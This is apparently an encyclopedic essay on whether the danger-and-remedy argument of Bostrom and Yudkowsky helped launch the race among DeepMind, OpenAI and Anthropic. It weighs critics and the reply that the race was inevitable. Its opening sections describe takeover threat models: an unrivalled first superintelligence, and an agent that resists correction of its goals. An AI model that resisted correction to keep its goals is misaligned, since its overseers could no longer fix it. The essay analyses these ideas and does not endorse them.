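# Did presenting AI as humanity's rescuer help start the race to build it?

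## The argument that AI is both the greatest danger and the best protection

The danger-and-remedy argument is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is both the gravest threat to humanity's survival and the best means of ending the other threats, so careful people should build it first. A few writers developed it in the early 2000s, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had no university post and had co-founded his own institute. Most AI researchers of the time ignored the subject. Critics now charge that the argument led the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to build the machines these writers had called dangerous, each company hurrying for fear that someone else would build them first. Others answer that such a race would have started anyway, or that it has gone better with people who worry about the danger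 leading it. Much of the dispute depends on what the argument claims, and it includes at least five claims that a person can accept or reject separately.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is too loosely connected to count as a single intellect. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. "Friendly AI" is the early name for a superintelligence whose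 goals are good for humanity, and Yudkowsky tried to describe how one might design such a mind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Researchers now speak more often of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and they distinguish it from capabilities, meaning what the system can do. A race, here, is competition in which each developer hurries because it expects others to build AGI first.

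### Bostrom's case for building it soon

Bostrom's six-page paper, which he calls a cartoonish sketch, is the clearest short statement of the argument. Most of it sets out the argument's premises. A superintelligence would do research better than any human, so it would quickly produce most of the technologies people can now foresee, from cures for ageing to weapons able to disarm a nuclear power. The step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. The first superintelligence might therefore have no rival, and nobody could stop it from carrying out its top goal.

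For that reason Bostrom puts great weight on the goals a superintelligence's makers give it at the start. An agent whose top goal is X has no reason to make itself want Y instead, since the change would make X less likely. So a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, and one that wanted only to make paperclips would resist any attempt to correct it.

In the fifth and last section, he considers whether people should delay superintelligence or hurry it along. He says first that it could end disease, poverty and ageing, then describes how it could go wrong. The builders might make the machine serve only themselves. A well-meaning team might make a mistake in designing its goals, as with the paperclip maker that converts the Earth into factories. Or the result might look good by present standards but permanently lack something essential to human life.

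The argument takes up a single paragraph. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble whatever anyone prefers. But once a superintelligence exists, it could reduce or remove other existential risks. His example is advanced nanotechnology, machines that would build things molecule by molecule and that people might use for war or terrorism. Humanity may avoid that danger altogether if superintelligence comes first, but if nanotechnology does, humanity will have to survive it and then superintelligence too. He concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

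In Bostrom's paragraph, "first" means before nanotechnology. He is comparing the order of two inventions and does not tell anyone to beat a competitor, although someone else could draw that conclusion from his remark that the first superintelligence might be unrivalled. He also gives little support for the steps in his argument. The inevitability of superintelligence rests on one sentence qualified by "likely", and he never discusses what happens when great care and great speed conflict.

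The slogan is also a weaker argument for speed than it sounds. *Astronomical waste*, another paper by Bostrom from the same year (2003), argues that utilitarians should care far more about the safety of technological development than about its pace, because whether humanity ever reaches the stars matters much more than how soon. The two papers are consistent if the first treats speed as a way to shorten the period in which other inventions could kill everyone. On that reading, there is no case for haste if it increases the total risk.

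### What the order of two inventions changes

An example with invented numbers shows when that happens. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives before people have superintelligence to help them, and that building superintelligence carries a 30% chance. Humanity survives only if it avoids both catastrophes.

| Order of arrival | Chance of surviving both | Total risk |
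|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, then superintelligence | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 44% |
| Superintelligence, which then removes the danger from nanotechnology | 0.70 × 1.00 = 0.70 | 30% |
| Superintelligence, which then halves that danger | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 37% |
| Superintelligence, which gives no help | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 44% |

Developing superintelligence before nanotechnology is safer only because the superintelligence can then help protect against nanotechnology. If *n* is the risk from nanotechnology, *s* is the risk from superintelligence, and that help removes the nanotechnology risk entirely, then putting superintelligence first lowers the total risk by *n*(1 − *s*), here 14 percentage points. This is the chance that nanotechnology destroys a world in which superintelligence would have turned out well.

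The result depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that superintelligence is equally risky whether it is built early or late. If the extra years give researchers time to learn how to make it safe, waiting could be the better choice. In the example, waiting breaks even when it cuts the risk from superintelligence from 30% to 12.5%, since 0.80 × 0.875 is again 0.70. That is a large reduction to expect from a delay, but it is needed only because the example makes nanotechnology so dangerous. If the risk from nanotechnology is 2%, waiting is better as soon as it brings the risk from superintelligence below about 28.6%, which a few years of decent research might well do. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how large and near the other dangers are. Nobody has built nanotechnology of the kind Bostrom feared in the years since, so his example is less persuasive than it was,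 and someone making the argument today would have to use another danger, such as an engineered pandemic.

The calculation also assumes that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. If humanity could refrain permanently, it would face only the 20% risk from nanotechnology, which is lower than the total risk in either order. But with these numbers, building superintelligence first remains the better choice as long as the chance that somebody would otherwise build it later is above roughly 42%. Someone can therefore accept the argument while being quite unsure that superintelligence is inevitable, and a critic has to show that lasting restraint is a real possibility.

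### Yudkowsky and the first mover

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, reached the same ordering and added the point that matters most for a race between developers. He had drafted the chapter by August 2006, and it appeared two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

His reasoning about nanotechnology is close to Bostrom's. He would greatly prefer that Friendly AI come first, because it would help people deal with nanotechnology and with nearly any other problem. Nanotechnology would yield enormous computers, which would make it easier to build an AI but no easier to make one friendly.

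But he wanted only Friendly AI to come sooner, not AI in general. He considered any increase in available computing power a net harm, because it would make it easier for less skilful people to build a dangerous machine by accident. He also thought that the most powerful techniques of the day were unsuited to building Friendly AI. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, were opaque, and their inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety. All three companies in the dispute went on to build their systems out of neural networks, so on this point they did not follow the chapter's advice.

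Yudkowsky adds what he calls the first-mover effect, which holds when the fate of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. The effect draws on an older idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer, would then spot further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). If that process runs quickly, a small lead at the start becomes an overwhelming one. Yudkowsky compares this to *Homo sapiens*, a species that was only slightly ahead of its cousins but ended up with all the technology. He thought such sharp jumps were the most likely course for AI, but admitted that he could not calculate how likely.

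He distinguished plans that work only if everybody in the world goes along, plans that need a majority, and plans that one group in one place can carry out. Giving up a technology for good would need everybody, and he thought such plans impossible. Slowing a technology down needs a majority and, usually, decades of political work. Raising a hundred million dollars for a project is hard, but far easier than changing world politics. The first-mover effect brings the problem within reach of a single group, because the group needs to get Friendly AI right only once, though it must do so on the first try and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. If no sharp jumps occurred, he added, one could still switch to the slower work of getting most AIs built well.

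In Bostrom's paragraph, the race is against a dangerous invention. Yudkowsky also worries that a careless team will build AI first, which means the argument no longer depends on nanotechnology. Suppose a careless team would run a 60% risk of catastrophe and a careful one 30%. If one of the two is certain to succeed, the risk is halved if the careful team gets there first, even in a world with no other existential risks. These figures assume that the careful team can join the race without making anyone hurry.

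The careful team Yudkowsky had in mind was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute meant to build the AI itself, and its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The same timeline says Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human morality, so the plan to build one came no later than the fear of it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) hoped to find the money and the people, solve the technical problems, and start a superintelligence before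 anyone else threw together an AI that could merely improve itself.

The institute never came close to building such a machine, and its ambition had softened by 2013. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) described a compromise over the institute's bylaws, under which it would build one only "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time, hoped that it would not have to, and noted that few people thought a non-profit research group had much chance of being first. He still thought superintelligence was probably inevitable.

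### Five claims in one argument

Taken apart, the argument contains these claims:

1. Danger: a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future, and its makers could bring this about by mistake.
2. Remedy: a superintelligence with good goals would remove, or greatly reduce, the other existential risks.
3. Inevitability: if superintelligence is possible, somebody will build it, so one group's refusal changes only who does it and when.
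4. First-mover advantage: whoever builds the first one largely settles how things turn out for everybody else.
5. Trust in one's own care: the people who are considering the project, or the people they back, would build it more safely than the others and would know whether they had succeeded.

The advice that follows depends on which of these claims a person accepts. Someone who accepts only the danger claim should want nobody to build superintelligence. Someone who also thinks it is inevitable should work out how to make it safe and give the results to whoever needs them, which requires no company and no large computers. The remedy claim is a reason to want superintelligence soon, but it gives little reason to care who builds it. First-mover advantage makes the choice of builder important, but a person who doubted their own competence would still look for somebody better to support. The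 argument is a reason for a particular group to build superintelligence only if the group also trusts itself to do so carefully.

The early texts do least to defend that last claim. Bostrom simply includes great care as a condition in his conclusion. Yudkowsky gives strong reasons to doubt the claim, at least when it is applied to other people. His 2006 draft opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He adds that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not necessarily fatal if the builders know that they do not know. Catastrophe comes from mistakenly believing that the machine will be friendly. He imagines researchers who accumulate methods that work without understanding why, and who trust the result to be kind because of vague expectations. The institute responded by aiming for a much higher standard of understanding,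 but a group with a high standard can still be wrong about whether it has met it.

Wei Dai, who had argued against the institute's plan in its early days, presses this point in the discussion of his *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He writes that a small team aiming for speed and secrecy cannot rely on its own checking, however many times it checks. He compares the problem with cryptography, which is simpler and better understood. Specialists there have published proofs that a system is secure, and it has sometimes taken years for anyone to notice that a proof rested on a false assumption, even though the whole field had every incentive to find the flaw. Another participant replies that experts can sometimes know that a system is secure in certain respects, and that a solution that really had survived thorough scrutiny might be worth using, though he grants that such a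 solution would be a great surprise.

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was writing for an existing AGI company. The three at the centre of the dispute came later:

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI in San Francisco.
- 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former employees of OpenAI found Anthropic.

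## The charge that the warning recruited the people who then raced

The charge is that founders of all three companies learned to take AGI seriously from people who were warning about it, and then set out to build it. These founders have said that AGI might kill everyone. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, collects some of their statements in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started around 2009. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei told an interviewer that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity.

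Critics explain the link between the warning and the race in several ways that are easily confused. Some think publicity alone did the damage, because if enough clever, ambitious people hear that a machine could decide the future, a few of them will try to build one. Others blame a style of reasoning that let well-meaning people justify almost anything. Still others think the founders wanted utopia or power and found a respectable reason to pursue it. These differences matter because they greatly affect how much responsibility the early writers bear. If the founders wanted power, for example, the writers bear less, since someone who wants power will find another excuse if nobody offers this one.

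### Objections from people who believed the warning

People who took Bostrom and Yudkowsky seriously objected to OpenAI almost at once. OpenAI initially promised to share its work with everyone, and within a week of its launch the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex. He granted that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, openness helps by preventing anyone from gaining too much power as the only owner of an AI. But openness also lets the most careless person in the world go first, and Bostrom and others feared that progress would be sudden.

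Ben Hoffman, another writer in the same circle, told the story as a fable in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post from before ChatGPT. Some good people worry that humanity will learn to build a superintelligent AI before it learns how to tell the AI what it wants. They warn others and ask for work on that problem before anyone rushes to make AI more powerful. Then "some other good people" listen. Hoffman says the claim in his title holds if there is anything people can do now about the risks, because a company that speeds up AI leaves less time to do it. Speeding up does much less harm if nobody can do anything useful until the machines exist.

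Both writers thought OpenAI's founders had accepted that the danger was real but had come up with their own remedy instead of following the early writers' advice.

Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, has written the most detailed version of the charge from inside the field. In August 2026 he began publishing a series of posts about what had gone wrong. People working on alignment had planned to advance it faster than capabilities, and he thinks they mostly did the reverse. His *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) calls this "pessimization", which means producing the opposite of one's stated goal, though not necessarily the worst possible outcome. Much of the post concerns technical work that he thinks sped AI up, but he says he is not confident that faster AI has been bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to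 do the large-scale forecasting needed to judge that. He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they promise should not hold great power, and that a community that never holds them to account should not have it either. Showing that AI has gone well so far would therefore not refute his argument.

Ngo also describes a habit he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which a person treats an outcome as so certain that their own contribution hardly matters, and so becomes one of the main forces pushing the world towards it. His central example is Altman's first email to Musk about OpenAI, in which Altman reasoned that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first. Another example is a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good by calculation. In 2017 the foundation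 gave OpenAI $30 million and received a board seat. The grant looked like 3% of OpenAI's funding, because backers had pledged a billion dollars. But they seem to have given only about $133 million, so the foundation had supplied more than a fifth of all the charitable money OpenAI ever received.

The example shows how badly a donor can misjudge its own share, but it is weaker evidence that the donor changed the course of AI. Torres reports that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024, which is more than four hundred times the grant. Open Philanthropy may have mattered a good deal to OpenAI's early years and its reputation among people who worried about AI, but it did not pay for what came later.

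Ngo's explanation of how careful people came to reason this way begins with their habit of justifying work by its marginal effect, meaning the difference it makes to what would have happened anyway. Estimating that difference requires them to imagine how the world would have gone without them. Nobody can check such a story, so a person who wants an exciting job can usually find a version that justifies taking it. Colleagues who might have objected mostly kept quiet, partly because they feared criticising powerful people and partly because the community's norms of politeness required them to assume good faith.

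The clearest case is the argument about overhangs. An overhang is a stock of unused computing power, money or known methods that would allow a sudden jump in capabilities once someone exploited it. Some safety researchers argued for faster progress now, so that less of this stock would build up and later progress would be smoother. That could be right if some other input, such as the supply of chips, limits how far AI can go. But Ngo saw people use the argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back, an assumption that fails if people speed up every input.

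He includes himself in the criticism, saying that the pull of money, prestige and power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing, he went back to an old post by Adam Shimi on the community's reluctance to criticise AGI companies and found that he had downvoted it, he thinks because he feared alienating OpenAI. He had also accepted Altman's claim that faster progress in algorithms would relieve an overhang in computing power. He stopped believing it when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add more computing power.

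This is good evidence of how employees persuaded themselves, but weaker evidence about the founders. Ngo says he does not treat people's stated motives as authoritative, so he has to infer motives from results, and bad results can also follow from sound reasoning. He also has a stake in the story, because he now works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is for something to have beliefs and goals, and he faults the field for neglecting it. MIRI's researchers did most of that work, and Ngo judges them less harshly, but Wei Dai objects that MIRI had itself planned to build a superintelligence.

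A researcher from a small group called ACS offers a rival explanation in the discussion under Ngo's post. In early 2023 the group discussed what was holding language models back, including having no space to write out intermediate reasoning, as a person does on paper. They saw an easy way to increase capabilities, so they published nothing and continued their theoretical work. Afterwards they had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and nobody gave them credit for holding back. The same researcher points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, became known because he had joined OpenAI before he left and spoke out, and that someone who had refused to join would have shown more foresight but received no attention.

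If that is right, people who had pushed AI forward would come to lead the field even if most of its members had behaved as Ngo wishes. The members who held back would be harder to see. Ngo's facts would still be true, but they would be weaker evidence of how the typical member reasoned.

Another reply, *did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), considers whether the community could have done much else. It lists six political battles at OpenAI, including the move to a for-profit structure, Amodei's departure and the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, and counts two as wins for people worried about safety. One was over Musk's departure. The other stopped OpenAI from becoming a fully for-profit company, and it took sustained pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general. If the community had demanded accountability from leaders, it might therefore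 have found only that it had no power to enforce it.

That seems a fair doubt about what safety researchers could have achieved once they were inside, but it does less to answer the complaint that they should not have gone in. Ngo advises people to choose as though they were deciding for many others too, since others copy respected colleagues and often reason the same way. He compares someone who joins a race to steer it with an investor who says the market is a bubble but he will sell before it bursts. One investor might manage that, but everyone who tries makes the bubble bigger.

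### Critics who distrust the whole project

Ngo thinks alignment is a real and extremely important problem. Most critics outside the field do not share its priorities and look for the cause of the race in the founders' hopes.

The best-known version comes from Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics. Their paper *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) is named after an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, and the Extropians were their optimistic, libertarian branch. Singularitarians expect a sudden leap in machine intelligence, and cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe. The other three are the rationalist community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong, effective altruism, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate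 our decisions. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, and they think its promise of utopia explains why so many people treat AGI as an obvious goal. They add that nobody can properly test the safety of a system without a defined purpose, so researchers should build AI for specific tasks instead.

The order of events gives this account some support, since the Singularity Institute planned to build a superintelligence at least as early as it feared one. Torres notes that Legg wrote for SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had created in 2001, whose stated subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". That looks more like enthusiasm than alarm. If some founders already wanted superintelligence when the warnings reached them, the warnings did not recruit them, though they may have given them a nobler reason to go ahead.

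The bundle includes people who want opposite things. By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for an international treaty to halt AGI research, with air strikes on data centres that broke it, while Altman was running OpenAI. A set of ideals that both men are supposed to share cannot by itself explain why one of them builds AGI and the other wants to stop it. In Salon, Torres adds that many of these people believed somebody would build AGI eventually, and thought themselves clever enough to be the right ones to do it. These claims of inevitability and of trust in one's own care explain a decision to found a company much better than the shared ideals do, and they bring Torres's account close to Ngo's.

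Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies how automated systems affect people's rights, mainly object to treating AGI as inevitable. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), they argue that people start by supposing AGI might exist one day, come to treat it as given, and then fit every other policy around it. As a result, they say, the public debates how to align a superintelligence, and hardly anyone asks what kinds of AI people want, who should develop them, or under what limits. As an example, they quote two longtermist writers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who call it a "tempting plan" to align a superintelligence and rely on it to solve our other problems. This plan repeats the remedy claim, although MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that some challenges will arrive before a superintelligence can help.

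Müller and Spielkamp also object to the arithmetic. Multiplying even a 1% chance of affecting the far future by an almost infinite number of future people makes any harm limited to people alive today negligible by comparison. They think the probabilities in such calculations are personal guesses about unprecedented events, and that the mathematics makes these guesses look like measurements.

Their paper is about which problems governments and funders attend to, and it does not try to explain why anybody founded DeepMind or Anthropic. They cite Yudkowsky's 2023 demand for a shutdown as a gloomy example of determinism, but this works against their argument, because a person who asks governments to stop a technology must believe it can be stopped. Yudkowsky's 2008 view that giving up a technology for good was impossible would have suited their case better.

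Karen Hao and Adam Becker put more weight on power. Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, compares the large AI companies with colonial empires. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Amodei tells her that OpenAI looks for systems to practise on that are not yet AGI but present some of the same difficulties. Hao replies that this logic works only if AGI is coming anyway, and that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable". She thinks its huge models, and the race to match them, could have come only from its particular mixture of billionaire backing, ideology, and Altman's drive and talent for raising money. Ngo thinks she goes too far, because computing power kept getting cheaper and somebody else would have become able to build such models. His objection does not answer her point about size and speed. Cheaper chips make it likely that someone would eventually have built a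 large language model, but they do not show that several companies would have been spending billions on them by the early 2020s.

Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) covers more of Silicon Valley. He argues that promises of superintelligence, space settlement and escape from death let very rich people present their own growing power as humanity's salvation. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture and campaigns against the race, fully accepts the danger, but his history of the AGI companies has some of the same elements. *The Compendium* (2024), which he co-wrote, says the race is driven mainly by "utopists", people who want to build AGI themselves to bring about the future they prefer.

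In Becker's view, the warning made little difference, since the same people would have pursued the same power for some other stated reason. Ngo thinks it mattered a great deal, because many of the people involved would not have helped to build AGI unless someone had persuaded them that it was the responsible thing to do. Becker could be right about some people and Ngo about others, and a company needs employees as well as founders.

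### What shared friends and money can prove

Torres's main example is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who calls AGI by far the biggest risk of this century. Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him of the danger. He invested in DeepMind in 2011, and in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round of $124 million and put in $25 million himself. In 2023 he was among the first signatories of the institute's open letter, which asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models and complained of an out-of-control race. Torres compares people like him to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain.

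The charge of inconsistency is hard to dismiss, even if Tallinn hoped to make the companies safer from the inside. But it doesn't show that he caused the race. Peter Thiel, an investor who had helped Yudkowsky start a series of conferences on AI, had already given DeepMind $1.85 million when Tallinn invested, so Tallinn cannot be the reason DeepMind exists. He invested in Anthropic at the start and supplied about a fifth of the round, which probably made the company bigger or helped it get started sooner. Amazon's later investment of $4 billion suggests that Anthropic would eventually have found other backers, though it might not have been able to wait for them.

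Much of the rest of the case is about who knew whom. Legg commented on Yudkowsky's posts, Altman moved in circles full of rationalists, and many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists. But in the 2000s the people who took AGI seriously had only a few places to meet, so a person's presence on the same mailing lists and at the same conferences doesn't show whether they were persuaded there or arrived already wanting to build it.

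Better evidence would be a founder who changed plans after reading the argument, or a company that would have run short of money without a particular meeting. Torres offers some evidence of this kind. Hassabis asked Thiel for money after speaking at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was partly teasing, but his remark is testimony about a decision, which is stronger evidence than a list of shared acquaintances.

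It would also help to look at people who do not fit the pattern, such as the many who read LessWrong and founded nothing. Yann LeCun, who helped to found Facebook's AI laboratory, was still unpersuaded by the argument in 2024, as the reply to Ngo notes. So a large company could build a serious AI laboratory without anyone there accepting the danger, although this does not show that it would have raced towards AGI unprompted. Torres's boldest claim, that there would probably be no race without the "doomers", therefore goes well beyond the evidence in the article. The narrower claim, that DeepMind might not have got started when it did, is much easier to believe.

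### Doom as advertising

A separate accusation is that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Such talk makes their products seem very powerful, and it may lead governments to worry about the far future instead of the present. Müller and Spielkamp make a careful version of the second point. They write that profits are safe if people keep control of superintelligence and no longer matter if people lose it. Worrying about superintelligence therefore does not hurt the companies in the near term, and safety research can make them look responsible while they avoid answering for present harms.

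The leaders of the three AGI companies have voiced alarm. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman has since compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, and Amodei has written that "humanity needs to wake up".

But the heads of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, and in January 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, complained that such talk was doing damage. Investors have campaigned against it too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, are "a form of murder". If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, the firms and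 investors with the most to gain from selling it would presumably be repeating them.

This is strong evidence against the claim about the industry as a whole. It is weaker evidence about three younger companies, which had to attract scarce researchers and might have gained from seeming to handle something momentous. Even for them, the timing fits the cynical view poorly, because Legg called AGI his greatest worry when DeepMind was a year old and had nothing to sell, and the early writers gave their warnings before any of the three companies existed.

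The advertising claim also fits badly with the charge that the warning recruited the founders, although critics sometimes make both. If Altman and the others never believed in the danger, the early writers did not convert them. Both claims can hold only if the founders' fear was sincere at first and later became useful. Musk is perhaps the easiest person to suspect of this. He spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, a year before he helped found OpenAI. In early 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI.

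## The reply that the race would have happened anyway

The most common reply to the charge is that the warning made very little difference. By the early 2010s computing power was cheap, neural networks had begun to work well, and some of the world's richest companies were competing for the few people who understood them. On this view, other people would by now be in much the same race even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written nothing and nobody had founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

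This reply usually combines three claims, that AI would have kept improving, that somebody would have openly set out to build AGI, and that a race to build it would have begun when it did, in the 2010s. The earlier claims can be true without the later ones. Companies that only wanted better translation and advertising could have improved AI for decades without mentioning AGI, and a laboratory that announced in 2030 that it was trying to build AGI might have had no rivals.

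### Deep learning from 2011 to 2017

Deep learning is the training of neural networks that have many layers. Researchers had tried it for decades with mixed results. The main change around 2012 was that they had more data and much cheaper computing. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network now called AlexNet in an annual contest for programs that label photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture. AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up 26.2%. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of a conversation between Hinton and Google's chief scientist. Nvidia had developed such cards for video games.

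The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* describes how the big internet companies then began to compete for the researchers. Hinton and his two students formed a company because a buyer would pay about ten times as much for it as an employer would pay them in salaries. They auctioned it at a Lake Tahoe casino during the field's main conference, and Google won. Peter Norvig, one of Google's research directors, told MIT Technology Review that Google had also asked whether Hinton would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". In Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021), the other bidders are Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu, and DeepMind, which dropped out early. So the warning had reached DeepMind's founders, but the other three bidders were rich enough for the auction to have gone ahead without DeepMind.

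Google had already started a deep-learning project, Google Brain, in 2011. Jacobs mentions in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* that Dean, one of the project's founders, wrote his undergraduate thesis on training neural networks in 1990. Yudkowsky was a child at the time. Another founder, Andrew Ng, later compared worrying about dangerous AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Facebook's laboratory followed in December 2013 under LeCun, who did not believe in the danger either. Hinton did come to believe in it, but he became prominent for warning about it only in 2023, when he left Google.

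By 2015 technology companies were spending about $8.5 billion a year on AI deals, four times the 2010 figure, according to The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016). The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote in 2016 of an arms race for talent among Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Baidu. A team at Baidu had broken the rules of the photograph contest by testing its program more often than the organisers allowed. But these companies were competing over staff and products rather than racing to reach AGI first, and few of their employees expected anyone to build it soon.

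In 2017 eight researchers working at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. The leading earlier networks processed the words in a passage in order. A transformer compares every word with every other word at once, so it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. One of the eight, Noam Shazeer, helped invent all the main designs that language models now use, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Their paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, presents the transformer chiefly as a faster and more accurate way to translate between languages and does not discuss AGI or its dangers.

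The Chinese developers are a more mixed case. Baidu was bidding for Hinton in 2012, but the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, two months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player in China. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told the outlet 36Kr in 2023 that curiosity had led him to buy thousands of chips before ChatGPT existed. He does not seem to have needed the warning, but by then DeepMind and OpenAI had spent years making AGI a respectable goal, so his example is weak evidence of what would have happened without them.

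All this makes it very likely that AI would have kept improving. The people who built the field in those years talk about money, bigger computers and better products, and two of the most important kept working while dismissing the danger. It is harder to say how fast AI would have improved. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, and from then on some of the industry's spending went to people who had heard the warning.

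### Who else wanted to build AGI

The ambition to build machines as intelligent as people is as old as the field. When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, they conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build intelligent machines on the principles of the human brain. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland, has said since the last century that he wants to build a machine cleverer than himself and then retire. None of these people started because they feared that someone careless would build such a machine first.

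So somebody would almost certainly have aimed at AGI, because several people already had. But they lacked money, and after decades of broken promises most other researchers avoided the subject or made fun of it. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, eight years after its founders had adopted their AGI mission, most of the researchers he met there thought of the mission as an eccentricity. If the goal seemed odd even inside DeepMind, ordinary commercial interest was probably not giving companies a strong reason to pursue it. This would surely have changed once programs could hold a conversation and write code. Somebody with a lot of money would then have announced the goal, though perhaps years later than DeepMind did.

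Even the danger-and-remedy argument might have come from someone else. I. J. Good's 1965 article on machines that improve themselves begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He added that such a machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good had made much of the argument almost forty years before Bostrom's paper, but his article started no race, presumably because nobody in 1965 had computers that made the project look possible. The argument was therefore not enough by itself, which supports people who give more weight to cheap chips than to essays, though the argument may still have determined who used the chips first.

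### Discoveries that several people make at once

The reply rests on a general theory about invention. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. It concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several such lists into a catalogue of 1,546 cases. Kelly takes this to show that inventors are nearly interchangeable.

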